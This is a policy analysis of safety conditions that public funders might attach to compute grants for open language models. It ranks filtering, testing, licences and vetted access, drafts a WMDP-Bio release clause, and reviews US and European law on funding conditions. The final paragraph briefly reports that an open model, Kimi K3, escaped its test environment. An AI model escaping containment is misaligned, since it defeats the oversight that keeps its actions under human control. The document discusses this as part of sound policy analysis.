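From 2 December 2026, a change to the EU AI Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to systems whose makers should have foreseen such output and took no reasonable precautions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it covers images, video and audio, so it hardly concerns a text model like Apertus. An open licence does not exempt a university that publishes an image generator. A funder that made such a builder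 filter and test for this material would add little to what the law already requires.

Builders also have more reason to care about their legal status than they did a year ago, because the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that within a month the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, a duty from which open-source builders are not exempt. A university that makes an honest mistake probably faces little risk at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that relies mainly on discussions with developers and uses formal powers only when these fail.

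### Reuse, reproduction and delay

Four million downloads of Apertus show that people want an unrestricted Swiss model, but they don't show how many people would have gone elsewhere if it had come with BLOOM's licence. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to estimate that loss. It distinguishes releasing a model from making it usable, and calculates what people need to run one. Even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers.

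By the same method, the larger Apertus model needs about 168 gigabytes of memory at full precision. Three H100s would hold it, and they cost about $75,000 to buy or $6 an hour to rent, at $2 per processor. Many university groups can afford that, so a release restriction would deprive them of a model they could run themselves. A model with 400 billion parameters, like the one EUROPA plans, would need 12 processors at the same precision. Fewer groups could run it themselves, so fewer would miss the weights. The others would need cheap access through somebody else's machines, which a restricted release could still provide.

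Reproducing a model requires code and data as well as weights. Solaiman and colleagues note that published code is largely useless to outsiders if it depends on software libraries that only the builder has. Published data can also be reused in other projects. EleutherAI's Pile, a text collection of about 1.3 terabytes, went into many later datasets and models, including Meta's first LLaMA. A condition that requires filtering the training data preserves most of that benefit if the builder publishes the remaining text. Other groups could still retrain the model, although they couldn't fully check the filter if the builder kept the removed documents private.

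Hugging Face argues that responsible open projects necessarily take longer to release because they deal with legal and ethical concerns beforehand rather than after something has gone wrong. It doesn't say how much longer. For scale, Apertus released version 1.5 about ten months after its first version. A 90-day review, like the one in the American pathogen policy, would have taken up nearly a third of the time when the first version was the newest, and a 30-day review would have taken up a tenth.

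Staff time is even less well measured. Suppose two people each spend three months on filtering, testing and reports. That is half a person-year, or about 3% of a year's work for a core team of 17, close to the 2.5% of computing time in the earlier example. The biologists who judge the results would cost extra.

### Independent safety research

Most safety findings a funder would rely on come from researchers who could inspect and modify a model. O'Brien and colleagues had to retrain their models to find out whether the effects of filtering last. People who can reach a model only through a company's online service can't do this freely. Even their simpler experiments are less reliable because, as Hugging Face points out, the service may hide the probabilities behind each word, replace the model with a newer version during a study, or alter questions and answers as they pass through.

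NTIA likewise lists slower research on safety, bias and the inner workings of models among the drawbacks of restricting weights. Its evidence is largely comments from interested organisations, including EleutherAI and Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. The technical points are still sound, but nobody has counted how many safety studies would have been impossible under vetted access, so the size of the loss is unknown.

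How much openness is lost by limiting access to vetted researchers would depend heavily on what those researchers may do. A supercomputing centre could let them retrain the model, inspect its internal calculations and keep using the same version, which would remove most of Hugging Face's complaints. The main loss would then be in who takes part, since a doctoral student with an odd idea or a critic of the developer may never apply or may be turned down. Hugging Face recommends giving access to outsiders with no ties to the developer and suggests that an independent organisation could approve the applications. A funder could adopt this by keeping both itself and the developer out of the decision.

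### The five conditions ranked

The table lists the five safety conditions from the least to the most costly for openness.

| Condition | Open-source status | EU exemption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment at application | Kept | Kept | A few days of staff time |
| Testing, with published results | Kept if the model passes | Kept if the model passes | Some weeks' delay |
| Filtering of hazardous data | Kept | Kept | Nobody gets the removed knowledge; outsiders can't fully check the filter |
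| Licence that forbids listed uses | Lost | At risk; depends on the bans | Legal uncertainty; harder to combine with other models |
| Vetted access or a sandbox | Lost | Lost in most forms | Fewer users and fewer independent studies |

Testing limits openness less than filtering does, because a model that passes loses nothing and the published results are useful to researchers. Filtering permanently removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher might have wanted. The gap between them is small, though, and someone who cares most about a quick release could reasonably reverse the order. The gap between these two and the licence is much larger.

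The licence is the worst trade-off of the five conditions. It reduces openness more than filtering does and gives less protection. Vetted access reduces openness the most, but it can keep a dangerous model away from strangers for a while. It does not reliably prevent leaks. Meta offered the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week.

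A sensible funder would therefore routinely ask for the first three conditions, leave out the licence, and reserve vetted access for models that fail a test. Hugging Face's own analysis suggests that a failure should count when open weights are riskier than an online service. Hugging Face accepts that this can happen if the misuse requires retraining that the service does not allow, the service could recognise harmful output automatically, and its safeguards resist simple tricks. Where these don't hold, keeping the weights private would achieve less.

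### A contract that requires both openness and safety

NAIRR, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and NSF's award to Ai2 all come with openness conditions. If a funder added a clause forbidding the release of dangerous models but left the openness condition unchanged, a builder whose model tested as dangerous would have to break one of the two. The builder's lawyers could also argue that the openness condition should prevail because it came first or was the purpose of the award.

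The contract should therefore require the builder to publish the weights under a standard open licence unless the model exceeds a stated test result. If it does, the builder must publish everything else, including the paper, code, scores and harmless data, which fully satisfies the openness condition. Delaying release has precedents in NIH's former 12-month limit for making papers public and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

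Here is how such a clause could work, with invented figures. The parties agree to use the shortened WMDP-Bio test of 868 questions. They retrain both the new model and the best existing open model on the same hazardous text, then compare their scores. The new model is released if it scores no more than five percentage points higher.

The five-point margin allows for chance variation in scores. If a model answers 60% of 868 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 868), or about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.4 points, treating their results as independent, so two equally capable models would usually score within 4.6 points of each other. A margin of one or two points would delay many harmless models by chance.

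Suppose the existing model scores 60%. If the consortium's model scores 62%, the consortium publishes it. If it scores 70%, the consortium has 60 days to repair the model and test it again. A repaired model that scores 64% can be released, while one that still scores 70% goes to vetted researchers. The parties repeat the comparison every six months. Once somebody else publishes an open model that scores 65% or more, the restriction ends automatically, because withholding the consortium's model would prevent little harm. This applies even if the other model had no safety testing, though the funder may dislike that result.

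The clause also needs deadlines for the funder. The funder could have 30 days to check the first report and 15 to check the second, and the developer could release the model if the funder didn't reply in time. A model that passes the first check would then wait at most 30 days, and one that needs repair would wait up to 105. If one model in ten needed repair, the average wait would be at most about 38 days.

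The funder should pay the last part of the award whether or not the model passes the safety test. If failing meant losing that money as well as being unable to release the model, the builder would have a strong reason to choose easy tests or report the results selectively. The clause must also cover intermediate versions of the model.

A programme has to write all this into its call for proposals, before it chooses a winner. Applicants can then judge whether the exception is acceptable, and losing teams can't complain that the winner received easier terms. For NAIRR, one more sentence in its openness rule would permit the exception, and individual awards could specify the test.

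### Public support and substitutes

Some supporters of open models could welcome conditions as protection. If a publicly funded model helped someone cause serious harm, ministers would have to explain why they had paid for it, and they might stop funding careful projects too. A builder that had published a test report could show them that report. The genetic engineering bills failed after NIH issued its guidelines, which gives this argument some support, though the scientists' campaign against the bills probably also helped defeat them.

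The EU's new ban on sexual images is a more recent example of legislators responding to visible harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after manipulated images from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The ban became law six months later and applies to universities as well as to X. This does not prove that the scandal caused the ban. It is even weaker evidence that better behaviour by public projects would have prevented the ban, since Grok is a commercial service and conditions on compute grants would not have applied to it.

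The argument against restrictions is that they send people to less careful developers. NTIA warns that limits on open weights could push investment and talent to more permissive countries, and that the risks will persist if other governments don't adopt similar limits. It was writing about national rules, but the concern also applies to grant conditions because switching models is easier than emigrating. A company that finds a university's licence confusing can immediately download a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba instead. It would probably get a stronger model, but with less information about the training data and perhaps no filtering for hazardous biology.

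Nobody has measured how many users would switch, and the number surely depends on what they need. Someone who needs a general-purpose English model has plenty of substitutes, while a company working in one of the smaller languages that Apertus covers may have none. This fits NTIA's expectation that targeted restrictions do less harm than broad ones.

The argument about substitutes is a strong objection to licences and vetted access but a weak one to filtering and testing, because hardly any legitimate user will abandon a model whose builder removed papers on making viruses more transmissible or published a test report. Filtering and testing also give a minister most of the reassurance that the first argument calls for. Vetted access would reassure a minister further, but for an ordinary language model it would mostly benefit competing developers.

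## Who may set the conditions and how they can be misused

A minister who wants a safety condition needs the legal power to impose it. Free speech law limits that power in the United States, and academic freedom limits it in Europe and Switzerland. Neither limit applies to private donors. A legal condition can outlast the officials who wrote it, and their successors may use it for something else.

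### What the US government may ask in return for support

The First Amendment stops the US government from suppressing speech, but it doesn't require the government to fund speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from advocating abortion. The rules restricted only the funded projects, so the organisations running them could still advocate abortion through separate projects funded with other money.

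In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a condition on federal funding for groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had barred the groups from spending the money on promoting prostitution and had also required them to adopt a policy opposing it. Nobody challenged the spending restriction. The Court rejected the policy requirement because a group could not profess a belief while spending federal money and then deny it in its other work. The government may therefore define the programme it pays for, but it may not use the money to control speech outside that programme. The Court admitted that this line is "hardly clear", since an agency can describe almost any demand as part of its programme.

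It is probably constitutional to require the builder of a funded model to filter its data, test the model and report the results. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring libraries that used federal money for computers and internet access to filter the internet, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Government Funding and Free Speech*. Similarly, a university that had to filter the data for a model trained on public machines could still train a model on unfiltered data elsewhere.

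A rule covering every model a university publishes would be harder to defend. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering apply even to privately funded experiments, but they govern laboratory work, while a similar rule for models would govern what a university publishes with money from other sources. In a 1984 case that the 2013 opinion discusses, the Court struck down a ban on editorials by federally funded public broadcasters. The ban applied even to a station that got 1% of its budget from the government and paid for its editorials with private money.

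An agency would also take a risk by making a builder sign a public pledge. If NSF required Ai2 to endorse the Seoul commitments, Ai2 could compare this to the policy on prostitution. The comparison is imperfect because the Seoul commitments mostly cover conduct rather than opinions. Still, NSF could avoid the problem by writing the testing duties into the award instead.

These protections depend partly on where the recipient is. In 2020, in a second ruling on the same HIV programme, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the American groups' foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights. A foreign partner working abroad on an American project would therefore have a weaker defence than the American university.

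### Approval before publication

In 1989, NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute offered two universities about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart device. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer then had 60 days to decide. Philip Oyer, the Stanford surgeon who would have led the work, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) he feared he might not be able to voice his opinion if he disagreed with the majority view of the results. Stanford would not accept the clause, so the institute gave the contract to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object.

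Stanford sued and won in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the clause as a prior restraint, a rule that lets the government stop speech before publication. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional. Greene found that *Rust* did not justify the clause, because the clause bound the researchers even when they spoke on their own time and because its wording was too vague for a university, where free expression has special protection.

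The officer could block findings that might lead to wrong conclusions and so "threaten public health or safety", or that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, and how certain and how serious the threat had to be. He ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

The ruling came from a district court, so other courts need not follow it. Its first reason is also debatable, because another judge might consider findings from the funded project part of the programme. The second reason, vagueness, is the more useful warning, because a condition that let an official withhold any model he considered unsafe would be as vague as the heart institute's clause.

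The earlier example of a release clause is less vague. It names a test, a comparison model and a five-point margin, so the official has almost nothing to decide. A court might still object to the delay, since Greene held that even a temporary restraint is a restraint, and the clause could delay a model for up to 105 days, as long as the heart institute could delay a paper.

St. Louis University's acceptance shows a limit of this protection. A court can strike down a clause only if somebody challenges it, and most applicants would rather take the award than sue.

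### Whether model weights are speech

Greene's reasoning clearly covers a paper about a model but may not cover the model's weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil liberties group, points to court rulings that protect source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court applied the First Amendment to export controls on encryption software. The government had to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly. Another appeals court had gone further and treated such controls as a prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion.

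One reason to give weights less speech protection than source code is that nobody can read billions of weights. The group counters that weights capture the patterns of a vast amount of human writing and that users "read" them by running the model, which would make weights more expressive than encryption software. Courts have also recognised a right to receive information, which could protect people who download a model even if publishing it isn't speech by the builder.

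If model weights are not speech, an agency could restrict their release almost as freely as it sets rules for a laboratory. If they are speech, the Center for Democracy & Technology expects any approval scheme to fail unless it has objective criteria, a deadline and quick access to a court. An agency would be wise to include all three, since it can't know how the courts will rule and they would add little burden.

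Even a duty to disclose test results can raise a free speech problem, and noncommercial builders generally have more protection against forced disclosure than companies do. A court might see a duty to report to the government before release as informal pressure not to publish, or accept it as necessary for spotting serious risks. The group is most worried about tests of a model's opinions or knowledge, such as tests for hate speech, election disinformation and "scientific knowledge that is undesirable", which could cover some biology. But the group was writing about regulation, and a builder that agreed to the tests in return for computing time would have a weaker complaint.

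### Fundamental research

American universities also rely on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible, and should classify it if national security requires control. The directive allows restrictions on publishing unclassified, federally funded results only where a statute provides for them.

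A fully open model from a university fits this definition well, so a federal release restriction would conflict with the directive unless Congress authorised it. But the directive is presidential policy, so a later president can change it without Congress. It also does not bind foundations or state governments.

The University of Rochester's *Export Controls Information* warns that a clause requiring a sponsor's approval to publish can make a project lose the export control exclusion for fundamental research. Without that exclusion, a university might need a licence before a foreign student could work with controlled technology. An approval clause meant for one dangerous model could therefore complicate the whole project from the day the university signs. A duty to run tests and report the scores should not have this effect, because the builder remains free to publish.

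Some universities would refuse a release restriction even if the law allowed it. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a policy still in force in a 2016 version, bars research that requires secrecy, with some exceptions. It calls for access to the underlying data, the processes and the final results, so publishing a paper but withholding the weights might not satisfy it.

In 2002, the Defense Department drafted rules that would have required researchers to get approval before publishing or even discussing unclassified work paid for by the military, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2003). The department withdrew the draft after academics objected. COGR's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey by an association of research universities, found that the department was still the largest source of troublesome clauses. COGR warned that such clauses lead to long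 negotiations and sometimes cause universities to refuse the work. If a compute programme copied these clauses, careful model builders could turn it down, leaving it with those who would sign anything.

### European and Swiss protections

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected. Article 20 of the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching. Both allow limits that have a legal basis and are proportionate to their purpose, and neither gives researchers a general right to computing time. A narrow testing condition should meet that standard for limits. A ban on publishing an ordinary language model would be harder to justify, since the model's marginal risk is low. The Swiss protection matters even without an outside funder, because ETH Zurich is a public institution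 and must respect its own researchers' rights.

EU research grants already contain clauses that restrict publication. Under the European Commission's model agreement for Horizon Europe, grant holders must publish their results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules and legitimate interests. If the Commission has marked information as sensitive for security reasons, grant holders may need written approval from the Commission to release it. Projects that raise ethical issues must follow extra requirements from ethics panels, including any added after a check or audit. The Commission can reduce a grant if the holder breaks these rules.

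The EU would therefore have less to draft than NAIRR, whose openness rule has no safety exception. But Horizon Europe awards cash, so EuroHPC would have to write similar terms into its own calls for computing time. The agreement also has no test for when a model's weights are sensitive.

Another EU clause could restrict open weights for reasons unrelated to safety. Some calls limit participation to protect the EU's strategic interests, and their grant holders need prior approval to license results to organisations in countries the call does not cover. Publishing weights under Apache 2.0 licenses them to everyone in the world, so it would apparently require approval. The clause applies only where a call activates it, and a call for open models could waive it. Still, it shows that the EU is prepared to control who may use publicly funded results.

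The agreement requires grant holders to work only on civil applications "unless provided otherwise in the call conditions", so officials can easily lift the restriction for a whole call. The European Commission revised the ethics section in June 2026 to accommodate calls that allow dual use, meaning both civil and military applications.

Once both sides have signed, however, the Commission can't change an agreement on its own. Either side may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only if the other side signs, and it fails if the other side doesn't answer within 45 days. Disputes go to the EU's General Court, or to the courts in Brussels for most grant holders from outside the EU. A compute grant with a safety condition should copy these rules.

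### What limits private funders

The First Amendment binds only the government, so a foundation or company may require grantees to stay silent in return for funding. After the Stanford case, a federal agency would find it very hard to defend a clause like Thinking Machines Lab's approval clause, which sets no deadline and states no grounds for refusal. The company can use it because applicants are free to seek support elsewhere.

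Private funders have some accountability. An American private foundation must spend its money on charitable purposes and file a public tax return that lists its grants, and state attorneys general can act if it misuses its assets. These rules don't require it to publish the conditions attached to a grant. Companies answer to their shareholders and are subject to competition law, which might matter if a large developer used donated processors to hold back a rival's open model. In practice, builders are best protected if they read the contract and are able to refuse it.

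When NSF and Nvidia jointly fund a project, the Constitution limits the terms NSF sets but not those Nvidia chooses on its own. NSF could not safely ask Nvidia to impose a restriction that NSF may not impose itself, because a court could attribute the restriction to the government. Publishing both sets of terms would make such an arrangement easier to notice.

### How US grant conditions changed in 2025

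Recent American grant policy shows how a new administration can use funding to advance its own priorities. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It requires political appointees to review new funding calls and discretionary awards. The awards must advance the president's priorities where applicable, and peer reviewers may only advise. The order also directs agencies to add terms that let them end an award "for convenience", for example because it no longer serves the agency's priorities. Awards may not support initiatives that compromise public safety or promote "anti-American values", among other things.

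Other orders used funding in similar ways. One from January 2025 requires grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate discrimination law, and to accept that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act. The 2026 policy on pathogen research uses the same legal mechanism. Funding conditions can also be used to oppose AI safety rules as well as support them. A December 2025 order directed agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with AI laws that the administration opposes.

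Courts have stopped some of these measures, but slowly. In April 2025 the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands about its governance, hiring and admissions. A federal judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled in September 2025 that the cuts violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed. About two weeks before her ruling, the Supreme Court had let NIH end hundreds of other grants while a lawsuit continued. By five votes to four, it held that claims over ended grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money. A compute grant pays no money, so it's unclear where a builder would sue, and even one that eventually won would already have lost its computing time.

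### Writing clauses that are hard to misuse

A later administration could use a loosely worded safety clause to block a model because it disliked the model's answers on climate or gender. In July 2025, another executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers purchases rather than grants, but officials could read similar standards into a grant condition that demanded "trustworthy" AI.

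Narrow wording reduces the danger, because an official who wants to misuse the clause would have to change it openly. The table gives invented examples.

| Loose wording | Possible misuse | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model must not threaten public safety | An official blocks a model that embarrasses the agency | The model must not beat a named open model by more than five points on a named biology test |
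| The builder must filter harmful content | An official adds politically unwelcome subjects | The builder must filter documents on making viruses more transmissible, using the method agreed at signing |
| The funder must approve release | The funder never replies | Outside reviewers check the score within 30 days, or the builder may publish |
| The builder must follow the funder's safety policy | The funder rewrites the policy | The version in force at signing applies until the award ends |

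Narrow clauses can miss some dangers. A test limited to biology would not catch a model that was dangerous in some other way, and the funder could not add a new test partway through the award without the builder's consent. Reviewing the tests before each new award, rather than during one, would keep most of the builder's protection.

Careful wording also offers little protection against a funder that may end an award for convenience, because such a funder can punish a builder without using a safety clause. In the United States, this weakens the objection to safety conditions, since a narrow clause adds little to the government's existing powers. Officials could still use the clause as a respectable excuse for punishing a builder, so the award terms should limit the effect of a failed test to the release of that model and rule it out as a ground for ending other support.

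### What funders say they want

The US government has favoured testing open models more than restricting them. *Recommendations*, from NTIA's 2024 report, concluded that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights, though NTIA wanted to keep the option open. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, with the results made public where possible. It suggested using NAIRR to support research on the risks, which is a preference for safety research rather than a condition on builders.

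The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more enthusiastic about openness. It says the choice between an open and a closed release is fundamentally the developer's, and it asks the government to create a supportive environment for open models. A federal restriction on release would fit poorly with that position. But the plan also proposes requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration is therefore willing to attach a safety condition to funding when the hazard is specific, and requiring funded models to be tested for biological hazards would be a similar condition.

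The government's voluntary safety review of AI models, introduced in 2026, would not provide such a test. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently" leaves out open weights. The exclusion is not certain, because this is an opinion piece about a programme that has disclosed little. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they won more than they needed, and that publishing a model's weights should not excuse its developer from testing.

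If he is right about the exclusion, a funding condition would fill a gap, but NSF would be requiring Ai2 to run tests that the government does not ask of Meta when Meta publishes weights. Ai2 could reasonably complain, although Meta doesn't train its models with NSF's money.

European funders' priority is instead to depend less on foreign technology. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge asked for an open European model, and the licensing clause in some Horizon calls is meant to protect strategic interests. Neither aim rules out testing. A European funder might accept a release restriction more readily than an American funder would if the restriction also kept the model from foreign rivals. But it would then be restricting the model for industrial reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling those from safety reasons.

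The security incidents of summer 2026 do not seem to have changed the terms offered to noncommercial builders. The NAIRR Operations Center award, made after the first incidents, has no milestone for testing models. But NSF had set the terms before the incidents, so the omission does not show that it considered and rejected such a condition. Most of the incidents also involved closed models from large companies. MacCarthy gives one open example, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment without breaking into anyone else's systems. An incident involving a publicly funded open model would put far more pressure on funders, and they would then be writing their conditions in a hurry.
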